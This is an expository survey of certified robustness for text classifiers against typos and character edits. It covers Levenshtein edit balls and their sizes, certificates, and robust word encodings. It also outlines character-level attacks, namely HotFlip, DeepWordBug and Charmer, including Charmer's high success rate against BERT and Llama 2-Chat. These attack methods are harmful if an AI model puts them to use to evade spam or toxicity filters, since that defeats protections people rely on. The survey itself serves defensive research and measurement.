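# Guarantees for text models against typos and other character edits

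## What it means to guarantee a prediction against character edits

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, toxicity detectors and systems that sort news by topic are all classifiers. Changing a few characters can be enough to change the class, even when a human reader would overlook the changes, and anyone who wants a message misclassified can search for such edits. Certified robustness to character edits is the study of methods that prove that no edits within a stated limit will change the class of a given text.

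In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) trained a network in the ordinary way on AG-News, a standard collection of news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). The network correctly classified a story that opens "ky. company wins grant to study peptides" as Sci/Tech. It chose World when the opening was changed to "yk. company wins granf to st8dy peptides", which swaps two letters and replaces two others with keyboard neighbours.

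That network works on single characters. Several of the methods below require the convolutional design, which turns each character into a vector of numbers, slides a set of small filters along the sequence, each covering perhaps five or ten characters, and pools the results into one score per class. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and similar models are transformers, networks in which every position of the text can influence every other. Developers train them on a large amount of general text and then adjust them to a particular classification task. Large language models such as Llama 2 are mostly transformers too, but much larger. They predict the next piece of a text. To use one as a classifier, a developer puts the text into a prompt and compares the probabilities of the class names as the next piece. For both BERT and large language models, a subword tokenizer first cuts the text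 into whole words and fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only these pieces, and one typo can change several of them.

### Counting edits

A character edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one character. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of these edits needed to turn one into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

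The usual way to compute it is to fill in a table. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. The top row and the left column simply count 0, 1, 2 and so on, since an empty string needs j insertions to become j characters long. Every other cell takes the smallest of three candidates:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

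Here c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The first candidate stands for a deletion, the second for an insertion, and the third for a match or a substitution. For "team" (down the side) and "taem" (along the top) the table comes out like this:

| | – | t | a | e | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **e** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
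| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **m** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "e", column "e" compares "te" with "tae". The last letters match, so the cell copies the 1 diagonally above it, which counts the insertion of "a". The bottom right cell holds the distance between the full words, which is 2.

Swapping two adjacent letters, as in "taem" for "team", is a very common typo. In Levenshtein distance it counts as two edits, either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion. A guarantee against one Levenshtein edit therefore does not cover "taem". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) count swaps this way in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, while other authors treat a swap as a single edit. The altered news story above, with one swap and two substitutions, is at Levenshtein distance 4 from the original.

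### The guarantee

Let f be the classifier, x a text, and B(x) the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. A certificate is a proof that

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in B(x).

B(x) is often an edit ball, the set of all strings within Levenshtein distance r of x. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which a method can prove the guarantee.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under edits, even if the prediction is wrong. A network that labels every text Sports therefore qualifies for a certificate for every text at every radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the standard terms, describing a certificate as sound but not complete. It is sound because issuing it rules out a successful edit. It is not complete because a text without a certificate isn't necessarily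 vulnerable; the method may just have been too weak to find the proof.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defines edit distance over any chosen subset of the three Levenshtein operations, so a guarantee can cover deletions alone. *AdaptDel* (2025) cautions that such a distance can depend on direction. For example, one deletion turns "team" into "tem", but no number of deletions turns "tem" back into "team". Direction matters because the defender receives the text after the attacker has edited it. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the certificate must therefore cover the edits that turn the received text back into the original, so a defender who fears insertions must certify against deletions. When all three operations are allowed, the distance is the same in both directions and this problem does not arise.

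Authors also differ in how they limit the edits. An edit ball sets one limit for the whole text. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead allows the attacker one edit in every word, counts a swap as one edit, and keeps the first and last characters of each word fixed. Under these rules "the movie was miserable" may become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable". The first is five Levenshtein edits from the original and the second is two, so a ball of radius 2 excludes the first and includes the second. Neither kind of limit is always stricter, although the per-word limit allows more edits in longer texts and the ball's radius stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues limit each type of edit separately. In the peptide example they allowed two swaps and two substitutions by a neighbouring key, which permits the altered headline. A ball of radius 3 would exclude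 it, and so would the per-word rule, because the edit that produces "yk." moves a first letter.

Certificates also differ in strength. Some are deterministic and follow from a calculation on the network's weights. Others hold with high probability. Huang and colleagues run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and infer from the votes how far the majority could shift. Their certificate holds with probability 1 − α over the sampling, where the user picks the error rate α. The procedure abstains when the votes are too close.

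Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a marginal guarantee, which is weaker but takes far less computation. They tune a quick test on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, at most a fraction α of future inputs will pass the test even though an edit has flipped the prediction. On ImageNet photographs, with α at 5%, this cut certification from 1,950 runs of the network per image to one, while the share of images that passed fell from 70.06% to 56.11%. Passing the test no longer proves that the prediction for a particular input is unaffected by edits. The average also covers only inputs like those in the sample, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose which texts to submit as well as how to alter them.

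### Attacks on characters, from HotFlip to Charmer

The obvious alternative to a proof is to attack the model and count how many predictions stay the same. But that count depends on the attack, and character-level attacks have improved a good deal.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. Each character enters the network as a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter. The attack computes the gradient of the loss, which measures the model's error, with respect to this vector. The gradient's b-component minus its a-component estimates how much the loss would change if letter a became letter b. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible substitution in the text. The attack treats an insertion or deletion as a run of substitutions, because the later letters of the word shift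 along. It combines several edits using a beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step.

Changing one letter was sometimes enough to change the network's prediction. When "mood" became "mooP", the network's label for a story about Soweto changed from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. Such edits barely affected human readers. The median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones. Training the network on HotFlip's examples lowered the attack's success rate, but only from 98.16% to 69.32%.

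DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, needs no access to the model's weights. It scores each word by how much the model's output changes when the word is hidden or the text is cut off around it, then misspells the words with the highest scores. This is very effective against a model that looks words up in a dictionary, since nearly any misspelling turns an important word into "unknown". With up to 30 edits per text, the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network on AG-News fell from 90.5% to as low as 21.3%. A character-level convolutional network, which uses no dictionary, still dropped from 90.0% to 30.8%.

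*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, a later attack that needs far fewer edits. Charmer first tests every character, and every gap between characters, by putting a space there and recording the change in loss. It then tries every character of the alphabet, and deletion, at the 20 most sensitive positions and keeps the single most damaging edit. It repeats these steps until the prediction flips or the budget runs out. On the same BERT classifier for AG-News, DeepWordBug succeeded in 60.51% of cases with 11.75 edits on average, while Charmer succeeded in 98.51% with 3.68. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would therefore have made the classifier look fairly robust when it had almost no robustness. A faster variant of Charmer flipped 95.47% of the predictions of Llama 2-Chat 7B on movie-review sentences,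 so that model's size did not protect it.

Defences have also suffered from being tested only against earlier attacks. Huang and colleagues recall that months before ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, other researchers had broken six of the nine defences due to be presented there.

Against the encodings of Jones and colleagues, Charmer succeeded in 0.96% of cases when limited to the kinds of edit the defence assumes, and in 98.09% when it could also use characters other than lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues take this as a sign of false security. That seems right as a warning about deployment, since nobody can stop a hostile user from typing a capital or a digit. But no proof failed, because the new edits lay outside B(x), the set the guarantee covers. A certificate can mislead if its perturbation set is too narrow, but readers can check that set in the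 statement of the guarantee, whereas an attack test doesn't show them what its search missed.

### Robust, certified and attack accuracy

Three figures summarise how a model does on a whole test set, and papers do not always distinguish them. Robust accuracy, the figure of most interest, is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly on every member of their perturbation set. A text x with true class y counts towards it only if f(x') = y for all x' in B(x). Attack accuracy is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after one particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which the method also supplies a certificate.

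For the same model, texts and perturbation set, the three always stand in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

A text counts towards certified accuracy if the model's prediction is correct and there is a proof that the prediction is constant on B(x), so it also counts towards robust accuracy. If the model is right everywhere in B(x), the text survives any attack, because every text the attack produces is in B(x). If the certificates hold only with high probability, the left-hand inequality also holds only with high probability.

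A model's accuracy against an attack can be much higher than its accuracy against every permitted edit. Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level network for movie reviews on examples generated by the HotFlip attack, then allowed one swap and one keyboard-neighbour substitution per sentence. The network's accuracy was 63.9% against HotFlip, but 34.8% when they tried every permitted string. For nearly half of the sentences that the network classified correctly under HotFlip, the attack had missed a permitted edit that caused an error.

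Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, report the full chain for character-level convolutional networks on AG-News, as averages over three training runs, with deterministic certificates:

| Accuracy on AG-News | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Robust (every string tried) | 62.07% | out of time |
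| Under attack by Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| On unaltered text | 74.80% | 74.80% |

At radius 1, the attack missed a harmful edit in only about one text in a thousand. The certified bound is much looser. For about 23% of the texts, the networks were right on the entire ball but the method could not prove it. Without the exhaustive check, we could not tell which of the two bounds was loose. That check did not finish at radius 2, so the experiment shows only that the true robust accuracy there is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

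## How many strings lie within a few edits, and why checking them all fails

An edit ball is finite, so in principle one can certify a prediction by running the classifier on every string in it. For the AG-News networks in the table above, this worked at radius 1 but ran out of time at radius 2 because the ball contains too many strings. For a short string, one can calculate the ball's size by hand.

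### One edit

One substitution can turn a string of n characters over an alphabet of q letters into any of n(q − 1) different strings, because there are n positions to change and q − 1 other letters to put in each.

An insertion puts one of q letters into one of n + 1 gaps. Some of these choices give the same string. For example, adding an "a" to "cat" gives "caat" whether it goes before or after the existing "a". We can count each result once by allowing a new letter in front of an existing one only if the two differ. Each of the n gaps in front of a letter then has q − 1 options and the gap at the end has q, so there are (n + 1)q − n distinct results.

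Deletions coincide as well. Removing either "o" from "book" leaves "bok", so there is one deletion for each run of equal letters. If ρ is the number of runs, the ball of radius 1 contains

1 + n(q − 1) + (n + 1)q − n + ρ

strings, where the leading 1 is the original string. For "cat" and a 26-letter alphabet this is 1 + 75 + 101 + 3 = 180. With the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard it is 663.

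### Two edits and more

Levenshtein found the number of distinct strings that t insertions can produce, a result that Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, restate as

Σ C(n + t, i)(q − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to t,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With t = 1 it reduces to the count above. For two insertions into "cat" it gives 1 + 5·25 + 10·625 = 6,376.

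The formula depends on the string's length but not on its letters. Pi and Zhang (2025) give a short proof in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*. Start with a string of n zeros. A string of length n + t contains at least n zeros exactly when at most t of its characters are nonzero. Choosing i positions for the nonzero characters, and one of q − 1 letters for each, gives the terms of the sum. For any other string x, scan a longer string from left to right for the first letter of x, then for the second, and so on. Every character skipped while looking for a letter must be one of the q − 1 others. Relabelling the sought letter as 0 at each step therefore turns a string made by inserting characters into x into one made by inserting characters into a string of zeros. Pi and Zhang prove that this matches the two sets one to one.

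Deletions have no such formula, because the result depends on how the letters repeat. Both "cat" and "aba" have three letters in three runs, but two deletions can reduce "cat" to "c", "a" or "t", and "aba" only to "a" or "b". According to Bar-Lev and colleagues, t deletions from a string with ρ runs produce at most C(ρ + t − 1, t) strings and at least the sum of C(ρ − t, i) over i from 0 to t. For three runs and two deletions the bounds are 6 and 2, so they are loose even for strings this short. Deletions contribute little to the total, because they don't involve choosing a new letter.

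At radius 2 the edits also combine, and different combinations often lead to the same string. Sorting the results by length keeps the count manageable. The table does this for "cat" and for a string of one repeated letter, again with 26 letters:

| Length of result | Edits that lead there | From "cat" | From "aaa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | two insertions | 6,376 | 6,376 |
| 4 | one insertion, at most one substitution | 5,726 | 3,851 |
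| 3 | at most two substitutions, or an insertion and a deletion | 2,001 | 1,951 |
| 2 | one deletion, at most one substitution | 100 | 51 |
| 1 | two deletions | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **14,206** | **12,230** |

A second edit has multiplied the ball of "cat" by 79. In longer texts the factor is much larger, because there are more places for the second edit. A text without doubled letters has about (2q − 1)n neighbours at distance 1. Making r such edits, and dividing by the r! orders in which one could make them, gives roughly

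((2q − 1)n)^r / r!

strings at radius r. For 100 characters and 26 letters that is about 5,100 strings at radius 1, 13 million at radius 2 and 22 billion at radius 3.

Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, prove that this same expression is an upper bound for the condensed neighbourhood, which is the ball without the strings that begin with a shorter string from the ball. The condensed neighbourhood matters in searches of biological sequences. The bound does not hold for the full ball. For "cat" at radius 2, the expression gives about 11,700, fewer than the 14,206 strings in the table. For long texts and a fixed radius, though, it describes the full ball's growth well.

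### Counting with an automaton

For longer strings the usual tool for an exact count is a Levenshtein automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts it if it lies within k edits of a given word. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) sets out the construction and draws the automaton for "abc" with two edits. Each state is a pair (i, e), where i is how many letters of the word the machine has dealt with and e is how many edits it has used. There are four possible steps:

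- Reading the next letter of the word leads to (i + 1, e).
- Reading any other letter as a substitution leads to (i + 1, e + 1).
- Reading a letter as an insertion leads to (i, e + 1).
- Skipping a letter of the word, without reading anything, leads to (i + 1, e + 1) and stands for a deletion.

The machine accepts if it can finish the word with e at most k. For "abc" and k = 2, i has four possible values and e has three, so there are twelve states.

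Counting the routes through this machine would give too large a number, since one string can take several routes, just as "caat" comes from "cat" in two ways. An algorithm can avoid this by tracking the set of all states the machine could be in after each character, so that every string follows exactly one path from set to set. Counting the strings of each length that reach each set then gives the size of the ball. The count can stop at length n + k, because no string in the ball is longer. Touzet's *On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighbourhood* (2016) gives an algorithm of this kind whose running time grows linearly with the length of the word.

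Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020) prove a simple lower bound in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods*: among all strings of a given length, a string of one repeated letter has the smallest ball. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the minimum for three letters at radius 2. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) use this bound in *CERT-ED* to compare how many texts different certificates cover. They judge that the automaton takes too much computation for that purpose, and put the exact count only about ten times higher than the bound.

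However, knowing the size of a ball doesn't certify anything. The automaton can count billions of strings without listing them because it groups together strings that reach the same set of states. A neural network may classify two strings in the same group differently, so checking by enumeration still requires running the network on every string.

### One edit in every word

The numbers grow much faster under the per-word budget of Jones and colleagues, even though their attacker may use only lowercase letters.

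Since the first and last letters of each word stay fixed, its variants are given by the radius-1 ball of its inner letters, plus swaps of adjacent inner letters. "The" and "was" each have one inner letter, which allows 25 substitutions, 51 insertions and one deletion, making 78 variants with the unchanged word. The inner letters of "movie" are "ovi", whose ball has 180 strings, like that of "cat", because both have three different letters. Two swaps bring the total to 182. "Miserable" has seven inner letters, which allow 175 substitutions, 201 insertions, seven deletions and six swaps, making 390 variants with the unchanged word.

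The attacker chooses an edit for each word independently, so the counts multiply:

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

Jones and colleagues give this figure for "the movie was miserable". Allowing one edit anywhere in the sentence, with the space counted as a 27th letter, produces a ball of only 1,247 strings.

Jones and colleagues report an average of 10^97 variants per sentence for the movie reviews of SST-2, a standard collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. Long sentences dominate this average. At 200 variants per word, a sentence needs about 42 words to reach 10^97, but a 20-word sentence still has about 10^46 variants, far too many to check. If the attacker may alter at most two words, the average falls to 5 million.

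### Where enumeration stops

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every string at distance 1 on four datasets. The time depended heavily on text length. Depending on the network, one SST-2 sentence took 2 to 4 seconds on average and one AG-News story 15 to 29 seconds. On a collection of full news articles, each article took 16 to 20 minutes, and the researchers cut the test to 50 articles. At distance 2, the check ran out of time on all four datasets.

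Checking every neighbour at distance 2 was far out of reach. A story with 20,000 neighbours at distance 1 has roughly 20,000²/2, or 200 million, at distance 2, which is ten thousand times as many. At the same speed, checking one story would take more than three days instead of 29 seconds, and the test used 1,000 stories.

Zhang and colleagues set a separate limit for each type of edit and met the same obstacle. In their main AG-News experiments, they allowed edits only in the first 30 or 35 characters of a story so that they could still check every permitted string. The table includes their figures and, for single edits, gives the largest set in each dataset.

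| Permitted edits | Strings per text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One substitution by a neighbouring key, SST-2 | 206 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| One substitution by a neighbouring key, AG-News | 722 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| Any one edit, SST-2 | 33,742 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| Any one edit, AG-News | 85,686 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| Up to four deletions and two neighbouring-key substitutions, in the first 30 characters | 7,499,469 | Zhang and colleagues |
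| Up to four deletions and one neighbouring-key substitution, in 300 characters | 20,252,321,116 | Zhang and colleagues |
| One edit in every word, SST-2 (average) | 10^97 | Jones and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues call enumeration infeasible for both of their specifications in the table. But they could enumerate edits to whole words, because a text has far fewer words than characters and each word has a short list of synonyms. Deleting up to four common words and replacing up to two others with synonyms gave at most 68,002 versions of a 56-word text.

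### Whether an exact check can avoid the list

No algorithm, even one that avoids checking every string, can quickly find the most damaging string for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think very unlikely.

The argument uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not-B or C". A text represents such a choice, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the attacker can flip any of its characters. For each clause, the network has a unit that computes max(0, 1 − k), where k is the number of true terms in the clause. This unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up these outputs and assigns the text to one class if the sum is above ½ and to the other if it is below.

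If the starting text violates at least one clause, some permitted edit changes the class exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. A fast, exact robustness check for all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT.

This network uses only ordinary components. Units of the form max(0, z), called ReLUs, are among the most common in deep learning, and the original transformer uses them too. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a similar reduction in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

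This hardness result applies when the number of permitted edits grows with the length of the text, as it does under a per-word budget. It does not explain why the check failed at distance 2. For any fixed radius r, the number of strings within r edits of a text of length n grows roughly as n^r, and complexity theory counts such polynomial growth as tractable. Enumeration failed at distance 2 because there were too many strings for the computer to check.

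The result also concerns the worst-case network, and particular designs can be much easier to check. The networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested have a single convolutional layer and add up its outputs along the text. If two edits are further apart than the width of a filter, no filter position covers both, and their combined effect on the scores is the sum of their separate effects. An exact search at distance 2 could therefore try only the pairs of edits that lie close together. Jones and colleagues instead use an encoding that maps most variants of a sentence to the same few inputs, which lets them compute robust accuracy exactly despite the 10^97 variants.

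The problem is hard because the method must always give the exact answer. A method that is sound but not complete avoids this difficulty and can be fast on every network. Most of the methods in the following sections give up completeness for speed.

### Edits that change the right answer

An edit ball can contain texts with different correct classes, a problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. Changing one letter turns "the film is now funny", which is positive, into "the film is not funny", which is negative. A classifier certified at edit radius 1 for the first sentence must give both sentences the same class, so it gets one of them wrong.

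Nearby texts with different true classes limit each other's certified radii. If two such texts are d edits apart and a classifier labels both correctly with certified radii r and s, then r + s must be less than d. Otherwise, some string on a shortest path of edits between them would lie within both radii, and the classifier would have to assign it both classes. For the two sentences with "now" and "not", d is 1, so both radii must be 0.

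Robust accuracy doesn't account for this, because it requires a classifier to give every text in the ball the original text's true class. On a text like the one about the funny film, a classifier that labels every variant correctly counts as a failure, while one that is insensitive to the word "not" may count as a success. Some of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy can therefore reflect sensible behaviour, but it is hard to say how much without having people relabel the altered texts.

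The number of edits that can be certified varies with the task. Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection usually draws on features spread over the whole article. Their results are consistent with this, although their edits insert, delete or replace whole words rather than characters. IMDB film reviews and emails from a spam collection both average about 230 words, but with the same method and settings, the median certified radius was 2 words for the reviews and 6 for the emails. Other differences between the datasets may contribute, since the spam task was also easier.

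Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were more often robust, even though they had more neighbours. AG-News stories that survived every single edit averaged 248 characters, against 221 for those that did not. For SST-2 the averages were 110 and 93. They attribute this to one character being less likely to change the meaning of a longer text. The design of the network may also contribute, because a network that adds up scores along the whole text gives each character a smaller share of the total when the text is long.

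A narrower perturbation set can exclude some of the edits that change meaning. Jones and colleagues keep each word's first and last letters fixed because psycholinguistic studies suggest that readers rely on them. This rules out "not" as a variant of "now" but still permits "fiend" as a variant of "friend". No rule based only on spelling can reliably distinguish a typo from a different word, because the same edit may produce either, depending on what the writer meant.

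## Robust encodings: giving a word and its typos one representation

If every typo of a word reached the classifier in the same form as the word, no typo could change the prediction. A spelling corrector tries to achieve this by restoring the intended word, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for the typos that cause them. The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues instead replace each word with a representative that it shares with most of its typos, and often with other words. This reduces accuracy somewhat on clean text, but it usually leaves the classifier with so few possible inputs that a computer can check them all.

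### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a small recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. For each word, its input is the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are identical to the network. Other typos do change it, and the network learns to correct them by training on film reviews with random typos added.

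The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything else. Pruthi and colleagues tried three replacements for "unknown": the original spelling, the neutral word "a", and the output of a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The second recogniser gave the fewest errors, 6.9 per hundred words against 10.6 with the neutral word, but the neutral word gave better protection. One well-chosen edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the second recogniser, accuracy under attack was 73.0%, and with the neutral word it was 75.0%.

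Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They apply every permitted edit to a word and divide the number of different inputs the classifier receives by the number of edits tried. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words kept their spelling, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. Each additional input gives the attacker another chance to find an error, so a corrector that is often wrong in the same way can be safer than one that is wrong less often but in many ways. On a paraphrase recognition task, however, the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelled names.

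Whether a corrector comes with a guarantee depends on how many edits the attacker may make. For one edit per sentence, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit, so their 75.0% is a robust accuracy. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and then searched for a second, so their 68.0% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a different pair might do more harm.

When every word can contain an edit, an exact check is infeasible. The recogniser reads the whole sentence, so a typo in one word can affect the correction of another, and the corrections can't be worked out separately. The only general method is to run the recogniser on every variant of the sentence, and there are far too many variants. Jones and colleagues attacked this kind of corrector under their per-word rule, and accuracy on SST-2 fell to 53.2%. Their search was very limited, so the robust accuracy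 may be much lower.

### The encoding function

A classifier with a robust encoding has two parts:

f(x) = g(α(x))

The encoding function α is a fixed map from texts to encodings, and the classifier g takes only the encoding as input. The developer encodes the training texts and trains g on them as usual. The classifier can have any design, and the same α can be used for many tasks.

For typos, α treats each word separately. If the text consists of the words x₁ to x_L, then

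α(x) = [π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(x_L)]

where π is a map from single words to encoded words. An edit inside one word can therefore change the encoding only at that position, which is not true of the recogniser.

A good encoding needs stability and fidelity. Stability means that a text and its variants share one encoding, or at most a few. Fidelity means that the encodings keep enough information for accurate classification. These properties conflict. Mapping every text to the same encoding is perfectly stable, but g would then give every text the same answer. Leaving every text unchanged preserves all the information but gives no protection.

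How much information an encoding can safely discard also depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a classifier that separates even from odd numbers loses nothing if 2 and 6 share an encoding, but one that finds the remainder after division by 3 needs different encodings for them. Jones and colleagues wanted one encoding for many tasks, so they kept different words distinct wherever stability allowed it.

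### From shared typos to clusters

The problem is now to sort a vocabulary into clusters of words that share the same encoding. Two words conflict if the same string is a permitted typo of both. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the attacker can turn "at" into "aut" by inserting a letter and "aunt" into "aut" by deleting one. If the two words have different encodings, "aut" can match only one of them.

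Drawing a line between every two words that share a typo produces a graph. With one edit per word and the outer letters fixed, the five words have these connections:

| Words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | auet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

"At" and "about" share no typo, because one edit to "at" produces a string of at most three letters and one edit to "about" leaves at least four. The graph still connects them through "abet".

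A typo gets the encoding of the most frequent vocabulary word that it could have come from, so "aet" gets the encoding of "at" rather than that of the much rarer "abet". As a result, typos of common words are more likely to share the intended word's encoding than typos of rare words are. A vocabulary word always keeps its own encoding, even if it is also a typo of another word, as "ant" is of "aunt". A string that is not within one permitted edit of any vocabulary word gets a special out-of-vocabulary encoding.

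The simplest clustering puts each connected component, meaning all the words linked by chains of lines, into one cluster. A typo of a vocabulary word then always has the same encoding as the word. Even if the rule assigns the typo to a more frequent word, both words share that typo, so a line joins them and they are in the same cluster. In the example, all five words form one component, so the classifier can't distinguish "at" from "about".

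To find something less drastic, Jones and colleagues put a number on each property. Let ρ(w) be the relative frequency of a word w, and let B_π(w) be the set of encodings that the attacker can reach by editing w or leaving it alone. The stability of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(wᵢ) |B_π(wᵢ)|

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Its highest possible value is −1, when every word has exactly one reachable encoding.

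For fidelity, they represent word i by a vector vᵢ with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each cluster has a centre μ, the average of its words' vectors weighted by frequency. With μ_c(i) as the centre of word i's cluster,

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

This is 0 if every word has its own cluster and falls as words merge. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, it falls by 2ab/(a + b), which is roughly twice the rarer word's frequency if the other word is far more common. Merging a rare word with a common one therefore reduces it only a little, while merging two common words reduces it a lot. The reasoning is that a classifier trained on the shared encoding will learn to treat that encoding as the common word and will make mistakes only on the few texts that contain the rare one.

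The combined objective weighs the two with a number γ between 0 and 1, and higher values are better:

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

An agglomerative clustering algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two connected clusters whose union raises Φ the most, and it stops when no merge would raise Φ. Because it never undoes a merge, it may miss the best clustering.

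Suppose, for illustration, that "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of the five words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 6%, "abrupt" 3% and "abet" 1%. With γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues used, the algorithm first merges "at" with "aunt", then "about" with "abrupt", and finally adds "abet" to the cluster of "about". The table compares the result with the two extremes:

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
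| Each word on its own | −1.12 | 0 | −0.784 |
| {at, aunt} and {about, abrupt, abet} | −1.01 | −0.181 | −0.761 |
| All five together | −1.00 | −0.545 | −0.864 |

In the middle row, "abet" is the only word with two reachable encodings, since typos such as "aet" go to the cluster of "at". Merging the last two clusters would remove that instability, but "abet" is so rare that Stab would rise by only 0.01. Fid would fall by 0.364, because "at" and "about" are both common.

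### Checking every reachable encoding

Since each word has its own encoding, the number of different inputs that g can receive is the product of the numbers for the single words:

|B_π(x₁)| × |B_π(x₂)| × … × |B_π(x_L)|

Suppose 17 words of a 20-word sentence have one reachable encoding each and the other three have two each. The classifier then has only 2³ = 8 possible inputs, however many strings the permitted typos can produce. Running it on all eight shows whether any permitted combination of typos changes the prediction, so this method gives the exact robust accuracy rather than a lower bound.

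With the agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 sentences had only one reachable encoding. For these, a single run of BERT is enough for a proof. The share was lowest, at 25%, on RTE, a task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Most texts in both datasets had fewer than nine reachable encodings. About one in 11,000 test examples had more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted these as failures without checking them. Their figures are therefore lower bounds, but the difference from the true values is negligible.

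Connected components raise the share of texts with only one possible encoding to 87% on SST-2 and 40% on RTE. The shares stay below 100% because texts also contain words outside the vocabulary. The stability argument doesn't apply to these words, so typos of the same word may fall into different clusters.

The same method gives exact results when the attacker may edit only a few words, because combinations that change too many words can be left out. On every dataset, allowing edits to four words per text lowered accuracy as much as allowing edits to all words. This is consistent with the small number of encodings, because if most words have only one encoding, misspelling them doesn't help the attacker.

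### Accuracy on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested the encodings on SST-2 and five other tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In MRPC and QQP, the model must decide whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it must decide whether one text implies another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The attacker followed the same per-word rule as before.

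The vocabulary was the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English, restricted to those in a standard set of word vectors. Each cluster's encoding was its most frequent word, so the encoded text was still a sequence of English words and BERT could use its earlier training. Out-of-vocabulary strings became the mask symbol, which stands for a hidden word in BERT's training. Jones and colleagues then trained BERT on the encoded texts of each task.

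They compared this with plain BERT, with BERT trained on four additional randomly misspelled copies of each text, and with the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues in its neutral-word version. For these three systems they could measure only attack accuracy, using a beam search. The averages over the six tasks were:

| System | Unaltered text | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
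| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| Connected components and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agglomerative clusters and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

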